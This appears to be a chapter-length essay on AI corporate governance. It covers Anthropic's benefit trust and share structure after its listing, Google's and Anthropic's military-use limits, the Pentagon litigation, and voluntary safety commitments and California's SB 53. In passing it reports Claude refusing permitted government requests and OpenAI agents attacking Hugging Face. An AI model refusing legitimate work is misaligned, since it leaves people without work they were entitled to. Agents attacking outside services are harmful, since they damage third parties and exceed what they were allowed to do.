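Shareholders normally elect a company's directors, and can remove or sue them. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it argued that these rights push directors towards profit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic also allowed its directors to weigh the public interest, but nobody could dismiss them for failing to do so until the trust was given that power. Anthropic did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary business. It wanted the trust to make sure that, in extreme situations, the company's leaders had reason to test models carefully instead of rushing to be first to market.

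The trust holds a special share, Class T, which earns no money and carries no general vote. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* how the trust's power was to grow. It would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The gradual start gave Anthropic time to correct an untested design. The board later expanded to seven seats.

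Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees now elect their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that can be renewed indefinitely. By late October 2026, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity, remained from the original group. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees at that time as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was vacant. Paul Christiano, one of the original trustees, has since joined the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

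Like Rogoff's central banker, the trustees have different priorities from the people who would otherwise decide, but they do not make the decisions themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They can request information, though the company may withhold it to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They also receive advance notice of some major steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, but this does not let them block those steps. Their right to approve some Risk Reports comes only from the scaling policy.

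The trust serves the same purpose as Anthropic, instead of serving named beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues explain that the company can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned enough stock for long enough. All of them have money at stake, whereas in OpenAI's case state attorneys general represent the public.

### Control after the listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first version of its prospectus, sets out five classes of share.

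| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | The trust | Electing and removing four of the seven directors | None |
| **F** | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | None |
| **A** | The public, and the founders personally | The other 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| **N** | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
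| **E** | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that filling one of the four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can fill only three seats by themselves.

For part of 2026 the trust had only three directors on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, names them as Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei,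 the president; and an investors' representative. For more than four months, therefore, the trust had only half the directors, although it had the right to a majority, and Dario Amodei could break a tie as chief executive.

The founders' share was new. It keeps 50.1% of the general vote however many shares Anthropic issues or the founders give away. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote it, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. It lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, which makes a takeover slower.

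Elster's doubt about self-binding applies here. The founders' share prevents outside investors from forcing the company to put profit first, but only the trust binds the founders themselves.

### Who can override the trust

Anthropic's original design allowed changes to the trust's powers in three ways. The trustees and shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could also make changes without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this third route a "failsafe" because it thought a new structure was unlikely to be right first time. The required majority rises as the trust gains power, so the commitment was supposed to become harder to change as Anthropic gained experience with the structure. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the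 lawyers' account says what percentage is required.

Just before the listing, loops found nothing in the company's charter that would let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. The failsafe therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. On that reading, the founders need employees' support to overrule the main check on them. Unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, Anthropic's would have a formal say. They might defend the trust for the sake of safety, but they also have a financial interest because they own stock or hope to.

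### If the trust wanted to delay a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in two weeks. The trustees think its safeguards are too weak, and management refuses to wait. The trustees have several options, each more drastic than the last. The times in the table are rough estimates and apply only if the trustees agree with one another.

| Step | Likely time | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
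| **Request evidence and advise a delay** | Days | Management, which can reject the advice and withhold some information |
| **Ask the trust's directors to force a board vote** | Days | The directors themselves, or the chief executive if he can still break a tie |
| **Fill any empty trust seat** | Weeks or months | Whoever holds the additional approval, if it applies to that seat |
| **Replace trust directors who side with management** | Days if candidates are ready, otherwise months | The same person or body, for one of the four seats |
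| **Have the new majority order a delay or dismiss the chief executive** | Days | Staff, by threatening to leave; founders and employees, by overriding the trust |

The second step is the most likely to work in time, but it depends on directors' votes. The trust chose these directors and can remove them, but it cannot tell them how to vote. They must also balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests, and could honestly conclude that the release should go ahead.

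If they did, the trust would probably miss the deadline. Kreps's seat stayed empty for many times the full two weeks. A late victory would still be useful because Anthropic could withdraw a model that runs on its own or its partners' computers, but it could not undo any harm the model had already caused.

The last step could cause a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. An override might be slower, since a shareholder vote at a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, but the threat of one could be enough. The trust can more easily influence a release months in advance, by choosing directors who would insist on strong safeguards before management promises customers a date.

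### The money at stake

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* puts the amount raised at $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock privately. With the extra shares the banks had an option to buy, the total came to nearly $120 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold.

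Anthropic has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion per quarter. Revenue is growing quickly, but the company has ordered capacity assuming that growth will continue.

Anthropic could probably afford a short delay. About $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the year from 30 September, and Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand even before the listing. A pause lasting years would be harder to afford, because the payments would continue while rivals took the customers whose spending was supposed to cover them.

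All seven private buyers received Class N shares, so they gained no general vote. Most of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts may matter more than their shares. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. If a delay reduced revenue, Anthropic could therefore lose some of its financing too. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

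The founders face temptation too. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would still leave each with about $4 billion.

### What investors can enforce

The listing increased Anthropic's legal liability for misleading statements about safety. Under US securities law, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the prospectus misstated or left out an important fact, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, such as a new Risk Report, investors have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. If Anthropic claimed to have run a safety test that it had skipped, and its shares fell when the truth came out, investors could seek damages.

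Anthropic's amended prospectus was less reassuring about AI-accelerated research than its August Risk Report. This may be partly because directors can be personally liable for a prospectus, while a company can word a voluntary report in its own favour.

The law has less effect on promises about the future, and courts often treat a general claim to care about safety as too vague to mislead anyone. The law also gives companies a reason to be cautious about making promises. Mowshowitz complained that the prospectus played down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He took it to mean that the company would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed its next training run. It had promised investors less than it was prepared to do, which was legally sensible but made its commitment weak.

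Delaware law also lets shareholders of a public benefit corporation sue directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) cites a press estimate that valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion, which would make a 2% stake worth $30 billion. The listing therefore made such lawsuits possible for thousands of investors who could not have brought them before. Few are likely to sue, because judges give well-informed directors wide latitude, and winning might lower the value of the shareholder's own shares.

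### An independent check, or a friendly one?

The designers' best argument is that the trustees have nothing to gain from a hasty release. They hold no stake in the company, and Anthropic cannot end their terms by declining to renew them. The directors they elect need not fear that disappointed investors will vote them out. Unlike most directors of OpenAI's Foundation, the trustees do not also sit on the company's board. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow when the founders' share lapses.

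One-year terms weaken this independence somewhat, because trustees need their colleagues' votes to stay on, and the others could quietly drop a lone dissenter. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about new appointments and notify the board's nominating committee, on which Daniela Amodei sits. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts companies that a single shareholder controls. The trust was designed to make the board more independent, but its power over the board qualifies Anthropic for this exemption.

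Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the appointments support his view. Liddell and Narasimhan, the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, made their careers in business and government. Most of the trustees made theirs in business, government, health or science. Experienced outsiders may be better than technical specialists at standing up to a chief executive, but they will depend more on his staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

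The trust's purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity", gives its trustees little guidance. Anthropic believes that staying at the frontier serves that purpose, and trustees can support or oppose almost any release depending on whether they accept this belief.

Outsiders have had little chance to judge how the trustees use their discretion. Shortly before the prospectus appeared, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. There appears to be no public record of a director elected by the trust opposing management. This could mean that the trust settled its disagreements in private, or that it never tried to restrain the company. Because November's training delay was voluntary, it is not evidence that the trust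 could have imposed one.

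## Limits on military use at Google and Anthropic

Governments pressed DuPont, Boeing and OpenAI to be more careful, but in military AI the government is a customer that wants fewer restrictions. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security.

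### DeepMind's conditions

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders sold on the condition that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes and that Google set up an ethics board. Google never named the board's members, and the board reportedly met only once, in 2015.

DeepMind's founders then sought a stronger safeguard, a separate legal structure like those that nonprofits use. They negotiated with Google for several years, arguing that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. In April 2021 DeepMind's leaders told staff that the talks had failed.

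By then DeepMind had little bargaining power. It lost about £477 million in 2019, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt. The founders' best chance of independence was before the sale, when Google still needed their consent and Facebook had also shown interest.

In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, and the combined unit develops the Gemini models. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its staff, with Gemini as the first model. The 2014 condition no longer kept the laboratory's work away from the armed forces, whatever legal force it once had.

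### Project Maven and the AI Principles

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used software to pick out objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. When employees found out, about 4,000 signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Google replied that the work was not for offensive use and that people reviewed the images the software flagged, but on 1 June 2018 it told staff that it would not renew the contract.

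Six days later Pichai published Google's AI Principles. Google said it would not design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and those whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. It said it would still work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

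The principles, which Pichai called "concrete standards", left Google wide discretion. Software that recognises vehicles has many uses, so it could help soldiers choose targets even if causing injury was not its principal purpose. Google did not say which surveillance norms it meant. Its executives wrote the principles, ran the internal reviews that applied them and could rewrite them without anyone else's consent. In March 2019 the company appointed an outside council to advise on such questions, but dissolved it less than two weeks later, after staff objected to one of its members.

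The principles did influence some early decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with the principles. It also lacked some required security certifications, so it might have lost anyway. By December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing the replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion.

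Google also became less willing to yield to staff protests. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The following month about 200 people at DeepMind signed a letter asking its leaders to end military contracts, but the letter did not succeed.

### Google removes its limits

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted its list of applications it had promised not to pursue. Demis Hassabis, the DeepMind founder, had sold the company on condition that the military would not use its technology. He now defended Google's new principles in an essay with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. They also argued that companies that shared democratic values should work with governments on AI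 that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

The case for helping democracies defend themselves is serious, and it explains why Google wanted to drop its limit on weapons. It is a weaker explanation for dropping the limit on surveillance, which had only ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. The competition was not new either, since Google made its promise a year after China announced its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

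A union representing some of Google's workers complained that the company had not consulted its employees or the public. That spring about 300 DeepMind staff in London reportedly tried to join a trade union, partly because of military sales. Their protest was much smaller than the one in 2018, and Google did not reverse its decision.

Google has since expanded its defence work. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

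### Anthropic's two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the companies that supplied Claude to the Pentagon accepted a special usage policy with fewer restrictions than the public version. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

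These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model once it was running on military systems, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

Anthropic's limit on weapons was also narrower than Google's. Anthropic objected to systems that could select and attack targets by themselves, whereas Google had ruled out AI for weapons in general. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This argument would weaken as the models improved. His objection to mass surveillance went further, because he thought AI made possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy location records and use AI to combine them into profiles of millions of people.

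In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" if it wanted Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so the other suppliers faced the same demand.

### From ultimatum to appeal

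Talks continued by email into February, and both sides made their disagreement public.

- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
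- **27 February:** President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.
- **3 March:** Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued six days later in California and Washington, D.C., because he had used two different laws.
- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the president's ban, Hegseth's order and one of the designations.
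- **8 April:** The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes its view that Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm".
- **27 August:** Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- **25 September:** The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.
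- **13 October:** Anthropic asked for a rehearing, including by the full appeals court.

The threats of 24 February were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The day after the formal designation, the official who had written the case against Anthropic emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. Lin cited both facts as signs that the government did not really fear sabotage. She found that it had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had not given the company a fair chance to respond.

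In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because it favoured regulating AI. The judges also applied different laws. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American supplier that means no harm.

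Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports.

The appeals ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work on those systems, but contractors can still use Claude for other work. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* notes that government lawyers had already retreated from Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling also prevents agencies from carrying out the president's wider ban.

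As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government argues that elected leaders and the law should determine how the armed forces fight. A supplier with its own rules might withhold help at a critical moment, and soldiers could not be sure that their tools would work. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a moderate version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but objects to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

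Katsas thought the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped government users from completing tasks more than once. A dispute had also arisen during a military operation overseas over whether the contract allowed Claude's use. At the hearing, Katsas suggested that testing the current model could not settle the matter because the Pentagon would soon need a very different one. His colleague Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

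Anthropic replied that it had never wanted a say in military operations. Its head of policy, Sarah Heck, swore that the company had offered a clause disclaiming "any right to control or veto lawful Department of War operational decision-making". *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* reproduces the clause. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argued that the appeals court had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

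The government's examples were less alarming than they sound. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the one civilian agency whose requests Claude had refused, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, was using the ordinary commercial model, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude when talking to a contractor, but Amodei then assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. However, an official testified that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon could phone it for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, the government had some basis for fearing delay in an emergency.

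The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do. It is a much weaker reason to order civilian agencies to stop using Claude, or to tell contractors to cut all ties with the company.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal for classified work within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted the clause Anthropic had rejected, which let the Pentagon use a company's models for all lawful purposes. It also published limits against using its models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for making high-stakes automated decisions about people.

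OpenAI and Anthropic stated much the same objections, but the limit on weapons in OpenAI's contract applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. After critics complained that the terms on surveillance were also weak, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

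OpenAI relied more on technology. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety software in place and involve employees with security clearance. Amodei called this safety layer "safety theater" in a message to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's deal. If the software works, it could block a forbidden use that Anthropic would never have seen. But it would also be a restriction built in by the supplier, and the appeals court accepted such a restriction as a reason to distrust Claude.

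| | Google's principles, 2018–2025 | Anthropic's two limits | OpenAI's 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was off limits?** | AI for weapons; surveillance that broke international norms | Lethal autonomous warfare; mass surveillance of Americans | Similar uses, but with the weapons limit tied to existing law and policy |
| **Where did the limits stand?** | In a policy Google published | In a usage policy that the Pentagon's suppliers accepted | In the contract and in OpenAI's software |
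| **Who could loosen them?** | Google alone | Anthropic alone | Both parties; the Pentagon could also change its own policy |
| **Who could enforce them?** | Nobody outside Google | Anthropic, if it learned of a breach | OpenAI, through its software and staff |

### What the refusal cost

The Pentagon spent months removing Claude. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September officials expected to move all classified work to other models by October. The BBC reported on 5 October that the military had stopped using Anthropic's products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC report, adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems.

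One of them was the Maven Smart System, a descendant of the project that Google left in 2018. The software company Palantir now runs it. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Palantir executive who said that replacing Claude had no operational impact. Palantir has an interest in reassuring its customer, but the military evidently found substitutes. Google's withdrawal had not ended Maven either. As in the model of two battery firms, when only one company refuses to supply a product, the refusal may affect who supplies it more than whether it gets supplied.

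Anthropic's direct loss was small. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, little more than a day's revenue at the rate the company reached in the third quarter of 2026. The indirect loss could have been far larger. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could eliminate between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers raised concerns with the company, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

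Lin's injunction prevented most of this damage less than a month after the ultimatum expired, and Anthropic later raised a record sum in its stock market listing. It therefore risked much more than it lost. The risk better measures how hard the decision was, because nobody at the company could have known in February that a judge would step in.

### Why did Google and Anthropic act differently?

Refusing was simpler for Anthropic because its contract limits were already in force and the Pentagon needed the company's agreement to change them. Google had to turn down new work repeatedly to keep its promise, and could drop the promise by editing a web page. But Anthropic's contract restrained only the Pentagon. The company could have agreed to remove the limits at any time, so the contract does not explain why it wanted to refuse.

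Public attention helped Google's staff to win in 2018, but when Google changed its general policy in 2025, there was no particular weapon or contract for people to object to. Anthropic faced a deadline that the whole industry was watching. After Amodei had publicly refused, signing would have been a conspicuous retreat, as it would be for the union Schelling described, which stakes its reputation on standing firm. If Lin is right about the government's motives, however, publicity also led the government to punish Anthropic, which might have lost only a contract if it had argued in private.

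Staff support mattered at both companies, but it was never overwhelming at Google. The 4,000 people who signed the Maven letter were about 5% of the workforce, whereas more than 90% of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023. Google could lose a dozen engineers, and later dismiss 50, without serious harm. Anthropic was smaller and had recruited many people on its reputation for safety, so it might have lost staff who were hard to replace if it had given in. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal.

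Business clients worried about being associated with Anthropic, but so many members of the public downloaded Claude that it became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend. By 2025, Google's principles did not have similar public support.

The difference may also lie in the convictions of the two companies' leaders. Amodei argued for the same limits in private emails and public essays, and accepted a serious risk to defend them. Hassabis had once made limits on military use a condition of selling his company, yet he defended the change in 2025. He may have sincerely changed his mind as AI and world politics changed. He also ran one division of a much larger company, and could not have kept the promise without Pichai's support.

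Despite its convictions, Anthropic did not keep all of its promises. It dropped its promise to pause in the same week that it refused the Pentagon. Amodei and his colleagues may have cared more about the military limits, or may have found them easier to keep. Anthropic could decline two uses of a model and keep the rest of its business, but a long pause would stop the work that the whole business depends on.

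Google dropped its limits on military use even though it depended little on military revenue, while Anthropic kept its limits despite a threat to billions of dollars. Google executives reportedly hoped that Maven would grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2% of the parent company's revenue at the time, and even the much larger cloud contracts were never essential to the company's survival. Google may have wanted good relations with the new administration for other reasons, since the government was also suing it in two antitrust cases. A government has more ways to put pressure on a company with many interests, even if each contract is small.

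### Can intentions hold without a strong device?

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that an organisation's leaders will sometimes keep a promise to their own disadvantage, even when nobody can force them to. No trustee, regulator or court required Anthropic to refuse, and its most powerful customer was demanding that it comply. The refusal resembles McClennen's resolute choice, in which people keep to a plan without a binding device.

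But the refusal had some external support. The fear of losing staff and credibility may have worked as a penalty for giving way, though nobody had designed it to. The courts also shielded the company from much of the harm from refusing. If Lin had refused an injunction and large customers had begun to leave, the directors would have had to make the decision again under much greater pressure. They might still have held out, but their choice in February does not show that they would have.

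It is also uncertain how the negotiations would have ended. Both sides exchanged draft contract language until 4 March, and the last proposals might have preserved the two limits or quietly weakened them. The government never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. If it had, and the courts had allowed it, Anthropic's intentions might have made no difference to how the Pentagon used Claude.

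Comparing Anthropic with Google cannot show why one held to its limits and the other did not, because the companies differed in nearly every respect. Anthropic was young, still under its founders' control and defending two narrow limits against a sudden ultimatum from the Pentagon. Google was a huge listed company with a broad promise, which it abandoned after seven years of gradual change. OpenAI faced the Pentagon's demand in the same week as Anthropic and accepted it, so the ultimatum alone does not explain Anthropic's refusal. That comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI was bidding for new classified work while Anthropic was protecting terms it already had.

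The age of the limits may matter more than any of these differences. Google kept its limits through the first years after the Maven protest, including when it withdrew from the $10 billion cloud competition. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was about two years old at the time of the ultimatum. The people who wrote its limits were still in charge, and no later chief executive has yet had to decide whether to keep those limits.

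## Company promises to governments and the laws that enforce them

Google and Anthropic set their own limits on military use. AI companies have also made safety promises to governments, which can pass laws to enforce them. California and the European Union have passed such laws, while the US federal government still relies mainly on voluntary promises.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden White House. The more concrete ones were to test models with outside experts before release, share information about dangers, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

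The White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action" in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies said they would keep to them until regulations covered the same issues. But the journalists O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the commitments did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The text that the first seven companies agreed to in July also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they could honour it without changing an existing product.

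Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators covering security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff had access. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

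The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17%. Eleven got none of the three available points, and no company got all three. The study's results section gives the average as 22.9%, but that must be a mistake, because the other five companies got at most two points each, so the average could be at most 21%.

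A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have kept a promise and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reason not to publish details of how they protect their model weights. Other scores are probably too generous. Fourteen companies received full scores for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they had no models that produced either. The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but doing so also helps to sell the models.

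### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more joined later. Each company had to state in its framework the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. This if-then commitment is much like Anthropic's promise to pause, but each company chose its own thresholds.

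Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks. Naver and Magic published theirs in the summer of 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42 did so around the time of the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had produced only a draft by then. It promised a revised version within three months but took six months to publish it.

That made twelve companies, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted twelve that December. The other eight signatories were IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some had an excuse. Inflection, for example, had largely stopped building frontier models. Others were still releasing advanced models, and the commitments gave no government the power to penalise these companies.

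Some companies published a framework without making the central promise. METR found that eight of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting development and nine gave them for halting deployment. Only six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and G42, gave both. Anthropic has since replaced its general promise to pause with narrower ones, and OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

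### California's SB 53

California was the first American state to make such frameworks binding. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers to test some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

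The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover topics such as dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the security of model weights, but the company decides its own thresholds and what to do when a model crosses one.

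A company must review its framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time without permission, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that regrets a promise can therefore remove it shortly before releasing a model, and the public may not find out until afterwards. Kydland and Prescott's proposal to delay changes to rules would have prevented this. But the company cannot legally ignore a promise that is still in its framework, whereas it could ignore the White House commitments.

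Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. Anthropic had revenue of about $1 million every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The threat of an investigation, and of a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules, probably matters more than the fine.

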